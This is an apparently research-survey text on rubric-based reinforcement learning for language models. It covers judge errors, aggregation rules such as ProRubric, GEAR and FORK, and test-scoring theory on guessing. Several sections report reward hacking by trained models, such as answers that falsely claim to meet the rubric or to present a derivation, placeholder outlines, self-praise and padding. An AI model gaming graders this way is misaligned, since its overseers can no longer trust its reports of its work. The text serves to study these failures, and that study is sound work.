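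The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and at every stage of training. A better judge therefore reduces the amount of this unintended credit without changing the kinds that occur.

Rubric writers can avoid some of it by splitting criteria. *Rubricon* (2026), which describes a system for generating rubrics, recommends splitting a criterion such as "includes the Greek alphabet and states that it has 24 letters" into two, so that a partly right answer earns explicit partial credit. It makes an exception for parts that are useless on their own, such as the latitude and longitude of a building. Splitting makes each verdict simpler, but by design it also lets a response keep the credit for the easy half.

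### Credit for empty assurances

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for false credit given to a response that contains none of what a criterion requires. In its example, a patient with a stent asks how often to come in for checkups and whether that depends on the region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines vary from place to place, but the judge gives it the credit anyway.

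They tested how common this is by editing 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion during training. One edit removed everything needed to meet the criterion and kept the general statements. A control edit removed general statements and kept the required content.

| Judge | Still gave credit without the required content | Still gave credit without the general statements |
|---|---|---|
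| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Compared with the control, removing the required content made a difference of only 11 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 25 with GPT-5.4-mini. A model trained with either judge has little to gain from supplying that content if a general statement is easier to produce. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B with these judges, the training reward rose while the score from a panel of three stronger judges fell.

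Credit for one unmet criterion can also reverse an update. Suppose four attempts score 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and the last score includes 0.2 for a criterion the attempt didn't meet. GRPO reinforces that attempt because its score is above the average of 0.5. Without that 0.2, the attempt scores 0.4 and the average is 0.45, so GRPO discourages it.

In their remedy, the judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three. Removing these checks and a related cap on the total reward lowered scores by 1.2 points on the hard part of HealthBench and 2.6 points on a test of reading dental X-rays, with one training run for each version.

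#### Claims that the answer meets the rubric

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) observed outright overclaiming in *OPD Before RL*. They first fine-tuned a model on answers from a larger teacher model, which could see the rubric and was told to maximise the rubric score. They then trained the model with GRPO on science rubrics, using Qwen3-32B as the judge. After 600 updates, a keyword search found claims of correctness or of meeting the rubric in 75.2% of responses.

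One task required a derivation in statistical physics. The model wrote that it had presented the derivation, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that it met the rubric criteria. This response received full marks, while another model's response that gave actual formulas scored 0.648.

The researchers regraded the flagged responses with the same judge, this time telling it to ignore such claims and to quote supporting text. The average score across all responses fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Before regrading, all eight attempts had full marks in 41% of groups, so in those groups the rubric score gave no GRPO training signal favoring attempts that did the work.

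The reward alone can't explain this behaviour. In a second version, the model wrote its own responses during the first stage and learned to match the probabilities that a rubric-aware teacher assigned to each next token. After the same kind of reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of responses, and regrading lowered the score only from 0.894 to 0.889. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had copied some claims of compliance from the teacher's written answers, and that the judge's errors then reinforced them.

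Dropping the instruction to maximise the score led to a different shortcut, in which the model wrote outlines that told the reader to "provide a quantitative example" without providing one. By update 896, a search for such outlines flagged 42.6% of responses, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

#### Adding a known error to the judge

These studies infer judge error from disagreement with a better judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) created the error themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B on an ordinary rubric judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response contained a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They tested each feature on instruction following and on health questions.

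In six of the eight settings, the model learned to collect the bonus, and the ordinary rubric score levelled off or fell. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, training without a bonus raised this to 47.4, and training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Because the researchers changed only the bonus, this is the most direct evidence that a judge's error can cause the damage. But the bonus is larger and more consistent than many natural errors, so the experiment doesn't measure how much damage an ordinary judge does.

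The model usually found the bonus sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. It began exploiting the bonus between update 68 and update 478 in all but two settings. In those two, it had not started by the end of training, perhaps because the feature was too rare in that kind of answer.

### The same judges with and without the rubric

A stronger judge doesn't solve the problem if the rubric rewards the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel models to compare answers from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B and from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

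| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Judge error still added to the loss in overall quality, which was about twice as large with the weak training judge as with the strong one in medicine, and about five times as large in science. But even the best case, the science model trained with the strong judge, won only 37.6% of comparisons with its original version when the judges didn't see the rubric.

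The wording of the comparison weakens this evidence somewhat. When judging without a rubric, the panel was told to count false claims, to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, and to rate conciseness among five qualities before giving an overall score. A neutral question about which answer is better might have produced a smaller preference for the original model. The comparison also involved no human readers.

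In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge scored the same responses on two sets of criteria. Training raised the score for coverage but lowered the score on criteria written by physicians, so the difference came from what the criteria checked.

### Credit for presence

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for an explanation in the rubrics by having a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts as presence-based or absence-based. Presence-based criteria reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer. Absence-based criteria reward it for avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented detail. The table shows how much of the rubric weight each kind carried and how much of that weight the model earned.

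| What the criterion rewards | Share of total weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific statements | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and formatting | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| All presence-based | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Respecting a constraint | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
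| Verified correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| All absence-based | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Almost all of the gain came from presence-based criteria. The largest improvement was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to nearly any medical answer, and specific statements improved much less. The average answer also grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

Some of these criteria reward wording that no reader needs. *Rubric Dropout* reproduces a RubricHub rubric with 16 criteria for a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a common joint injury. The rubric rewards answers that use each of two medical names for the injury at least twice, include the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and list three anatomical factors. It also rewards a brief, direct answer, but most of its criteria call for more content.

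Such a sum favours longer answers. The classified rubrics have about 26 criteria each, so an average criterion is worth nearly 4% of the reward. Suppose an extra paragraph has a 30% chance of meeting one more criterion and a 20% chance of introducing the answer's first error. On average, it gains about 1.2% of the reward and loses about 0.7% through the correctness criteria. If the answer already contains an error, it has already failed any criterion that requires no false statements, so further errors don't reduce its credit on that criterion.

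The evidence for this explanation is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. As training progressed, answers that met more presence-based criteria were longer (a correlation of 0.53) and made more claims (0.44), including more false ones (0.20). The share of false claims hardly changed with presence-based credit (−0.01), so answers seem to have gained errors mainly because they made more claims. Each configuration had only one training run.

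#### Longer and more hedged answers

*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports related changes in a 32-billion-parameter model. Its method rewrites broad questions as specific scenarios before generating rubrics. The researchers also trained a comparison model on the original questions. Its answers grew 56% longer during training, from about 14,000 to 22,000 characters, and used 114% more hedging language. If the 114% figure counts hedging phrases, their frequency per character rose by about 37%.

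On held-out questions, the same model met more of the reasoning criteria, but its success rate on criteria that prohibit something fell by 30 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the two kinds of criteria, which had similar weights. They say elaborating helps an answer meet the reasoning criteria but also makes it easier to violate a prohibition.

The model trained on rewritten questions gave much shorter answers, but they also grew, from about 3,000 to 5,000 characters. The paper doesn't report how much that model hedged, so it isn't clear how much of the hedging came from the broad questions and how much from rewarding a weighted sum.

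### Changing which criteria earn reward

If rubrics cause harm by omitting criteria, adding those criteria should help. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a shopping assistant, using the same training judge throughout. The table gives average helpfulness and two error rates.

| Training reward | Helpfulness | Repeated recommendations | Invented product IDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks only | 54.84 | 2.82% | 11.30% |
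| Criteria written for each query | 69.72 | 13.16% | 29.48% |
| The same, plus five general criteria | 68.83 | 1.56% | 7.67% |

Criteria specific to each query made the assistant more helpful but also led it to repeat products and invent identifiers. Adding five general criteria aimed at such errors, with 30% of the total weight, removed most of them and lowered helpfulness by less than one point. This is stronger evidence that missing criteria can cause bad behaviour than the medical correlations are, although it comes from one company's private benchmark. The fix requires the developer to know which errors to forbid.

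Yang and colleagues kept the rubric as written but removed a random selection of its criteria at each update. Every attempt in a GRPO group was scored on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. The table gives averages for the 8-billion-parameter model late in training. Excess credit is the share of criteria that only the training judge accepted.

| Criteria removed | HealthBench-Hard: Sonnet's score | Excess credit | ResearchQA: Sonnet's score | Excess credit |
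|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

The best scores during training were similar whether or not criteria were removed, so removal mainly slowed the later decline. Without it, late answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the length limit. Yang and colleagues suggest that a fixed template earns less reward when the criteria it satisfies are sometimes missing, but they offer this only as an intuition.

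Near-duplicate criteria make random removal less effective. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Removing them as a block raises that to 50%. Block removal improved Sonnet's score by 0.8 to 2.8 points over independent removal in all six combinations of subject and model size, though most of these comparisons used only one run of each kind. Both judges graded against rubrics, so the gains don't show whether a reader who never saw the criteria would prefer the answers.

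## Training experiments: changing how rubric criteria are combined

If a developer keeps every criterion in a rubric and changes only the rule that turns the verdicts into a reward, the content of the criteria can't explain any difference in the trained model's behavior. Mahmoud and colleagues attributed the decline in their medical models to incomplete rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests whether the weighted sum also contributes.

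### The weighted sum and its alternatives in medicine

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on medical prompts from RubricHub, using GRPO for 300 updates with three random seeds. Doubao-mini judged the answers during training, and a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the results on HealthBench. They report two scores. Coverage uses criteria written for each question, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness uses separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text.

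Training on the weighted sum raised the smaller model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the smaller model's training, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 23.8. Most of that drop came in the first 50 updates, which brought it to 35.9.

The alternative, ProRubric, adds up scores for two to five groups of criteria instead of scores for individual criteria. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric's 20 to 30 criteria into groups, each covering one phase of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies or deciding where to send the patient. It then rewrites each group as a paragraph ending in a failure clause, which names something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. The judge gives each group one yes-or-no verdict.

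The table compares these rewards with several controls on the smaller model. Length is in characters.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
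| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with graded credit per group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness, so long answers alone don't explain the fall. The researchers also tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to formatting and duplicates, and penalised needless tests, but these changes didn't help either. In theory, a large enough weight can make a hard criterion worth the effort, so other weights might have worked better.

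Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 points of appropriateness, about a third of the loss. Having the judge read the whole list and give one score from 1 to 10 recovered 10.7 points. Results also varied less across seeds with this method, from 36.6 to 36.8, compared with 31.9 to 38.8 for grouping. The larger model showed the same pattern, reaching 47.6 with the single overall score, 45.8 with ProRubric and 29.5 with the weighted sum.

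The failure clauses, which cover faults that no criterion mentions, made a smaller difference of 2.3 points. In the paper's experiment with edited answers, recommending an unnecessary high-risk test hardly changed the weighted sum but lowered the ProRubric reward by 5.8 points.

The researchers also tried a penalty for drifting from the original model. A strong penalty restored appropriateness to 49.3 under the weighted sum and 53.6 under ProRubric, but both models then wrote much like the untrained one, and the researchers conclude that the penalty restores appropriateness only by stopping learning. A moderate penalty worked better under ProRubric, which scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, than under the weighted sum, which scored 27.9 and 27.7. With the moderate penalty, ProRubric kept almost half of its gain in coverage and scored only six points below the untrained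 model on appropriateness.

### Partial credit within a group

The graded version of ProRubric scores each group from 0 to 3, so an answer can earn credit for meeting part of a group. It did about as well as pass-or-fail verdicts, so these results don't show that strict conjunction is better than partial credit, and the researchers don't claim that it is. None of the successful rewards scores every criterion separately and adds up the results.

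ProRubric changed the judge's task as well as the formula. The judge reads a description of the whole group and decides whether the answer satisfies it, so no conjunction is calculated from separate verdicts. Under strict conjunction, answers would rarely earn the reward for groups this large. If an answer met each of six independent criteria 60% of the time, it would meet all six only 5% of the time, yet the trained model satisfied most of its groups. The judge was probably forming an overall impression of each group, which would explain why grouped, graded and single-score rewards gave such similar results.

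The experiment is therefore good evidence against itemised scoring with a sum, but weak evidence about the credit curve. A direct test of the curve would combine the same set of separate verdicts using different formulas.

The single-group version did have one predicted drawback of coarse scoring. For about two-thirds of prompts, all eight attempts received the same reward, so those prompts gave GRPO no training signal. Coverage was 1.5 points lower than with several groups, but appropriateness was the same.

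### How much of the decline the sum explains

Even ProRubric left the smaller model 17 points below its original appropriateness. The researchers attribute the remaining loss to the sum across groups, which still rewards a model for adding material. The ProRubric-trained model's answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's. The researchers also note that the untrained model scores well on appropriateness partly because its answers are conservative and miss most of the coverage criteria.

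Two further comparisons suggest that the weighted sum is only part of the problem. In one, the researchers added a single criterion that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness under the weighted sum from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did, and raised ProRubric's score to 43.1. They don't count the criterion as part of their method because it covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria.

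In the other comparison, they fine-tuned the untrained model on ready-made answers, each the highest-scoring of six on the rubric. This raised appropriateness to 66.3, well above the score from any reinforcement learning reward, with HealthBench coverage about equal to ProRubric's. Using a rubric to select answers therefore did not cause the decline that came from optimising the weighted sum over hundreds of updates. However, the larger model's score on graduate-level science questions fell by 12 points.

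The size of the decline also depends on which judge scores the answers. A judge from the same family as the training judge found that appropriateness fell by 8.2 points instead of 28.1. GPT-5.6-luna gave lower scores overall but ranked the models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On answers that physicians had already labelled, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 for agreement with the physicians, close to the average physician's 0.65.

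When the judges saw no rubric, both preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum. They disagreed about ProRubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the ProRubric model in 67% of the comparisons with a clear winner, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%. The researchers note that they tested only single replies, although real consultations often depend on follow-up questions, and used models as judges instead of running clinical trials.

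### Science, dialogue and writing

The researchers trained separate models for three other domains and graded all four models on the same general criteria. The criteria were whether an answer addresses the main request first, adapts to the user's situation, avoids needless material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows the change from the untrained model.

| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
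|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

On writing tasks, the weighted sum made answers better, and the researchers have no firm explanation. One possibility is that models work extra material into a story instead of adding it at the end.

In science, changing only how criteria were combined did little. Grouping the original criteria recovered 2.6 points, and using one overall score recovered at most 3.2. Rewriting each criterion without grouping recovered about 2 points. ProRubric, which does both, recovered 7.5. Science criteria often require a derivation, so a model can't satisfy them by mentioning a topic. The weighted sum still rewarded correct but unrequested material, which made answers less focused.

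Extra material can be appropriate when breadth is part of the goal, as on ResearchQA, where the smaller model scored 62.9 with the weighted sum and 61.1 with ProRubric. Science rubrics have an average of 7.5 criteria per question, while those in the other domains have 27 to 32, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's form.

### Soft and strict dependencies

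Some criteria make sense only if another one holds. Credit for using evidence well, for example, means little if the facts are wrong. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, propose a method called GEAR that reduces the credit for a criterion when its prerequisites fail. A language model maps the dependencies in each rubric before training. The score for a criterion with one prerequisite is then

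adjusted score = judge's score × (q + (1 − q)λ)

where q is the prerequisite's own adjusted score and λ is the share of credit that survives if the prerequisite fails. They set λ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the criterion applies only if the other holds. A criterion with several prerequisites has one such factor for each.

Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for its use of evidence but only 0.1 for accuracy, which is a strong prerequisite. The adjusted score for evidence is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. A weighted sum would use 0.9, and hard gating, which removes all credit when a prerequisite fails, would use 0.

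Lv and colleagues trained two models with each rule, keeping the rubrics, training judge and data the same. The table gives average scores on three benchmarks, in medicine, writing and law, over three runs.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Comparing GEAR with hard gating nearly isolates the effect of shape, since both rules use the same verdicts and dependencies and differ in how sharply they reduce credit. GEAR, which gives partial credit, scored more than eight points higher. Comparing GEAR with the weighted sum isolates shape less cleanly, because GEAR also uses information about dependencies, which the sum lacks. When Lv and colleagues kept the weighted sum but wrote the dependencies into the criteria, they got about half of GEAR's gain. Random dependencies gave slightly worse results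 than no dependencies.

GEAR may also help by reducing the total weight of dependent criteria. When the training judge marked both a criterion and its prerequisite as met, GEAR still gave only 27% of the criterion's credit on average, and hard gating gave 19%. On a smaller set of human-labelled cases, GEAR gave 65%.

In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also found that strict rules did badly. They tested a veto, which withholds credit when an answer breaks a hard rule, and a reward that depends mainly on the lowest criterion score. They credit the veto to Rubric Anchors, a 2025 project. Averaged over six benchmarks, three models scored 2.9 to 5.1 points lower when trained with either strict rule than with the best weighted sum.

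These findings seem to conflict with the benefit of grouping in ProRubric, but the judging and the measures differ. With hard gating, one wrong verdict on a prerequisite removes the credit for everything that depends on it, whereas a judge that reads a whole group at once can overlook a small omission. Several of these benchmarks reward broad coverage, while ProRubric's largest gain was on criteria that penalise a buried decision.

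### Gates on essential criteria

A gate can also apply to a whole answer. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use one to train a model that answers questions about images. They divide criteria into essential and additional ones and set

reward = gate × weighted sum of all criterion scores

The gate is 0 if the answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or if it scores at least 0.5 but less than 1 on two or more of them. Otherwise it is 1. An answer with a weighted sum of 0.9 therefore gets zero reward if it scores below 0.5 on one essential criterion. A second gate gives zero reward to answers with faults such as endless repetition.

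The method first stretches the scores within each group of attempts, so whether an attempt passes the gate depends partly on how the others scored. Suppose all attempts score between 0.90 and 0.95 on two essential criteria. Stretching moves the lowest score on each criterion to 0.5, so an attempt that comes last on both receives no reward, even though it nearly satisfied them.

On each of three training sets, models trained with the method averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than models rewarded only for the final answer. The two rewards also differ in their criteria, scoring process and scaling, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect.

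Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, apply gates to whole groups of attempts. Their main reward doesn't come from a rubric. It measures how probable the model's reasoning makes a known reference answer, with extra weight on the words whose probability depends most on the reasoning. A group contributes to training only if it passes two checks:

- At least one attempt meets each criterion.
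- Every attempt in the top quarter by reward meets at least 60% of the criteria.

On a task of revising paragraphs from scientific papers, the gates raised the trained model's win rate against the original from 57.8% to 61.6%. On medical questions, the win rate rose from 54.2% to 56.1%. When Xu and colleagues instead added the same rubric verdicts to the reward as graded credit, the model did worse on both tasks and began returning paragraphs unrevised.

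The comparison suggests that verdicts too noisy to rank attempts can still identify groups that aren't worth learning from. It isn't evidence about the credit curve, because the gates leave the ranking within each accepted group unchanged.

### Making unnecessary sentences costly

Gates and dependencies change how much a satisfied criterion earns, but an extra sentence that satisfies nothing is still free. The FORK reward, which Ryu and colleagues built from precision and recall, charges for it. A language model measures precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, in four steps:

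1. It splits the answer into units of about one sentence.
2. It marks which units help to meet each criterion. Each criterion has one point of credit, divided equally among the units that address it.
3. It chooses a threshold for the answer and counts a unit as necessary if its total credit reaches that threshold.
4. It checks whether each unit is factually correct.

If three sentences make the same point, each gets a third of the credit for it, so repetition can push all three below the threshold. A useful sentence that no criterion covers gets no credit and counts as unnecessary, so precision still depends on how complete the rubric is.

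FORK combines the two measures with an F-beta score. With beta at 1, this is the harmonic mean:

reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean of precision and recall can't exceed twice the lower of the two. An answer with perfect recall and a precision of 0.1 scores 0.18, compared with 0.55 under a plain average. The harmonic mean also gives more reward for improving whichever measure is lower. At a precision of 0.3 and a recall of 0.9, a small gain in precision raises the score nine times as much as an equal gain in recall. Under a plain average, equal gains always raise the score equally, so a model can make up for errors by covering more criteria.

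Ryu and colleagues tested this difference by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each formula, using the same measure of precision. They saw the opposite trade-off. With the plain average, the model reached 55.3% precision but only 26.2% recall, because high precision made up for low coverage. With the harmonic mean, precision was 53.2% and recall was 32.5%.

This clean comparison of two ways to combine the same measures favours the harmonic mean. But the plain average already more than doubled the ordinary weighted sum's precision of 25.5%. So most of FORK's improvement in precision came from rewarding precision at all, which adds information about errors and unnecessary text, rather than from the shape of the formula.

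The next table shows how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's when a judge saw no rubric. The last two columns are percentages of comparisons won.

| Training reward | Recall | Average length | RubricHub medical questions | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 35.7% | 9,195 | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| Weighted sum plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 8,457 | 4.3 | 18.5 |
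| Weighted sum plus criteria added during training | 38.7% | 8,736 | 10.6 | 22.1 |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 3,584 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| FORK | 32.5% | 3,533 | 68.0 | 74.1 |

The ordinary weighted sum did even worse than the best coverage-based method, which added criteria during training. Using the judge's overall preference between answers as the reward produced nearly the same win rates as FORK, so FORK's main advantage over that simpler reward is better coverage.

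The two general criteria in the second row required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They helped much less than the single added criterion in the ProRubric experiment. One possible reason is that the ProRubric criterion carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight. Another is that a long answer almost always contains at least one unnecessary sentence or error, so a yes-or-no criterion gives the model no credit for removing only some of them. FORK's precision score, by contrast, rises with each one the model removes.

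The judge's instructions, taken from Mahmoud and colleagues, penalise false claims and long-windedness, so they suit a reward built on precision. Under different instructions, FORK's win rate on the RubricHub questions was higher, at 84.8%. In science, a version with slightly more weight on recall won 61.5% of comparisons, against 38.6% for the weighted sum.

### Less credit for what the model already does well

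An early use of concave credit with language models is *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), which applies a log-sigmoid function to scores from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer:

transformed score = log(1 / (1 + exp(reference score − score)))

Moving from two points below the reference to one point below raises the transformed score by 0.81, while moving from one point above to two points above raises it by only 0.19. The transformed score can never exceed zero, so a very good score on one quality can't make up for a very bad score on another. Adding the transformed scores for helpfulness and harmlessness therefore works like a soft conjunction, where the total is high only if both scores are good. A curve that is concave in each quality can make the overall reward penalize neglect of any one quality more heavily.

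Clipping is a simpler concave rule, in which credit for each criterion rises linearly with its score up to a cap. If the cap is 0.8, raising a criterion's score from 0.8 to 1 adds no credit, so the model can increase its reward only by improving on another criterion.

Huang and colleagues apply diminishing credit across training instead of within one score. Their method, Focal Reward, recalculates the weight of each criterion for every group of attempts:

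new weight ∝ original weight × (1 − mastery)²

Mastery is the average score on the criterion as a share of the maximum, with the best attempts counting most. Suppose two criteria start with equal weight and have mastery of 0.9 and 0.3. Their new weights are in the ratio 0.01 to 0.49, so the weaker criterion gets 98% of the total. The method also adds a small constant to keep a mastered criterion's weight above zero.

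Across three models and six benchmarks, Focal Reward beat the best fixed rule in all 18 comparisons, with average gains of 1.4 to 2.5 points. The improvement was largest on the criteria that the method weights more heavily. On general prompts, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 5.71 out of 10 on initially hard criteria with Focal Reward and 5.24 with fixed weights, while scores on easy criteria were almost identical. The model's answers were also about 20% shorter with Focal Reward.

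The judge, rubric and training method stayed the same, so the weights probably caused the difference. Updating them throughout training seems to matter most. When Huang and colleagues calculated the new weights once and then froze them, the average on four general benchmarks was 46.0, about the same as with the original fixed weights (46.1). With continual updates, it was 48.6. This supports shifting credit between criteria during training, but it doesn't test a concave score for a single answer, because the reward at any one update is still a weighted sum.

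Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, use a similar formula for whole goals, such as correctness, length and format. They scale each goal's rewards separately within a group, as Liu and colleagues proposed in *GDPO*, and multiply each result by

original weight × (1 − s)^γ

where s is the average reward for that goal, measured from 0 at its minimum to 1 at its maximum, and γ controls the strength of the effect.

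This can make training discourage an attempt it would otherwise reinforce. Suppose an attempt has an advantage of −0.5 for correctness and +1 for format. With equal weights, the total is +0.5, so training would reinforce a well-formatted but relatively poor answer. If s is 0.4 for correctness and 0.95 for format, and γ is 1, the total becomes −0.5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.05, or −0.25, so training would discourage that answer.

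In mathematics, the method beat the fixed-weight version on correctness in 12 of 15 benchmark comparisons, with gains of up to 5% on 2024 AIME contest problems. Each configuration had only one training run. Models trained to adapt the length of their reasoning gained an average of 3.8% in accuracy.

Both weighting methods assume that the model can raise a low score, but Wang and colleagues point out that this may be false. If correct proofs need 3,000 words and the length goal gives full marks only below 1,000, the average length score will stay low and the goal will keep most of its weight, even though the model can't raise that score without giving up correct proofs. A criterion that the judge often marks as unmet by mistake would also keep its weight.

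## Studies of test takers: guessing, omitting and partial knowledge

For about a century, examiners have argued about how to credit guesses, omissions and partial knowledge, and researchers have tested many scoring rules on real students. Massengill and Shuford (1966), in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, derived the best strategy for test takers under six scoring procedures. Most of this research concerns multiple-choice tests, where omissions are easy to count and the chance of a lucky guess is easy to calculate.

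### Number-right and formula scoring

Number-right scoring counts the right answers and gives nothing for an error or an omission, like the right-or-wrong reward for models. Formula scoring also subtracts a fraction of the errors:

score = right answers − wrong answers / (k − 1)

where k is the number of options per question. Frary (1988), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives the example of a student who gets 25 of 50 five-option questions right, gets 12 wrong and omits 13. The score is 25 − 12/4, or 22.

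A blind guess is right with probability 1/k and wrong with probability (k − 1)/k, so its expected score is

1/k − ((k − 1)/k) × 1/(k − 1) = 0

A student who guesses blindly on 40 four-option questions can expect 10 right and 30 wrong. If each wrong answer loses a third of a mark, the expected score is 10 − 30/3, or zero. The standard deviation is about 3.7 marks, so a lucky guesser can still score well above zero.

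The formula treats students as if they either know an answer or have no idea. A student who can rule out some options gains by guessing. In Frary's example, someone who eliminates one option on each of 15 four-option questions, then picks at random, can expect 5 right and 10 wrong, for a net gain of 1.67 marks. For many years, examiners still told students not to guess when unsure, and students who ignored this tended to score higher than equally able students who obeyed. Frary reports that almost all instructions now encourage guessing once a student can rule out an option.

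If every student answers every question, the penalty for wrong answers doesn't change how students rank. On a test of N questions with k options each, the score is then (k × right answers − N) / (k − 1), which rises linearly with the number of right answers. Formula scoring can therefore change the ranking only through the omissions it causes.

### Why omitting never raises the expected score

Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, argue that a student who wants the highest expected score has no reason to omit under this formula. If the student's favourite option has probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of

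p − (1 − p)/(k − 1) = (kp − 1)/(k − 1)

This is negative only if p is below 1/k. But the probabilities of the k options add up to 1, so the largest of them can't be below 1/k. Choosing the most likely option is therefore better than omitting, or as good when all the options look equally likely. In the answer-or-abstain formula, the penalty sets the confidence threshold at 1/k, the lowest confidence a student can have in their best answer.

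Students omit questions anyway. Frary cites surveys in which some students wrongly believed that random guessing would lower their scores. Frary also cites studies in which students went back to questions they had omitted and got more of them right than chance would predict, so they had lost marks by not using what they knew.

The argument assumes that a student's beliefs are accurate. On a four-option trick question, a student's favourite option might be right only 10% of the time, which makes the true expected score for answering −0.2. A timid student who omits the question does better than a bold one who answers it. Budescu and Bar-Hillel conclude that good instructions for formula scoring are very hard to write, partly because people misjudge their uncertainty and may have goals other than the highest expected score. They endorse number-right scoring. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali (2004),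 in *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests*, go further and call formula scoring irrational.

### Penalising errors or rewarding omissions

An examiner can give marks for omissions instead of deducting marks for errors. On a four-option test, a rule that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an omission and −1/3 for an error becomes one that gives 1, 1/4 and 0. Under both rules, answering raises the expected score when the test taker's confidence is above 0.25, and testing specialists have treated the rules as equivalent.

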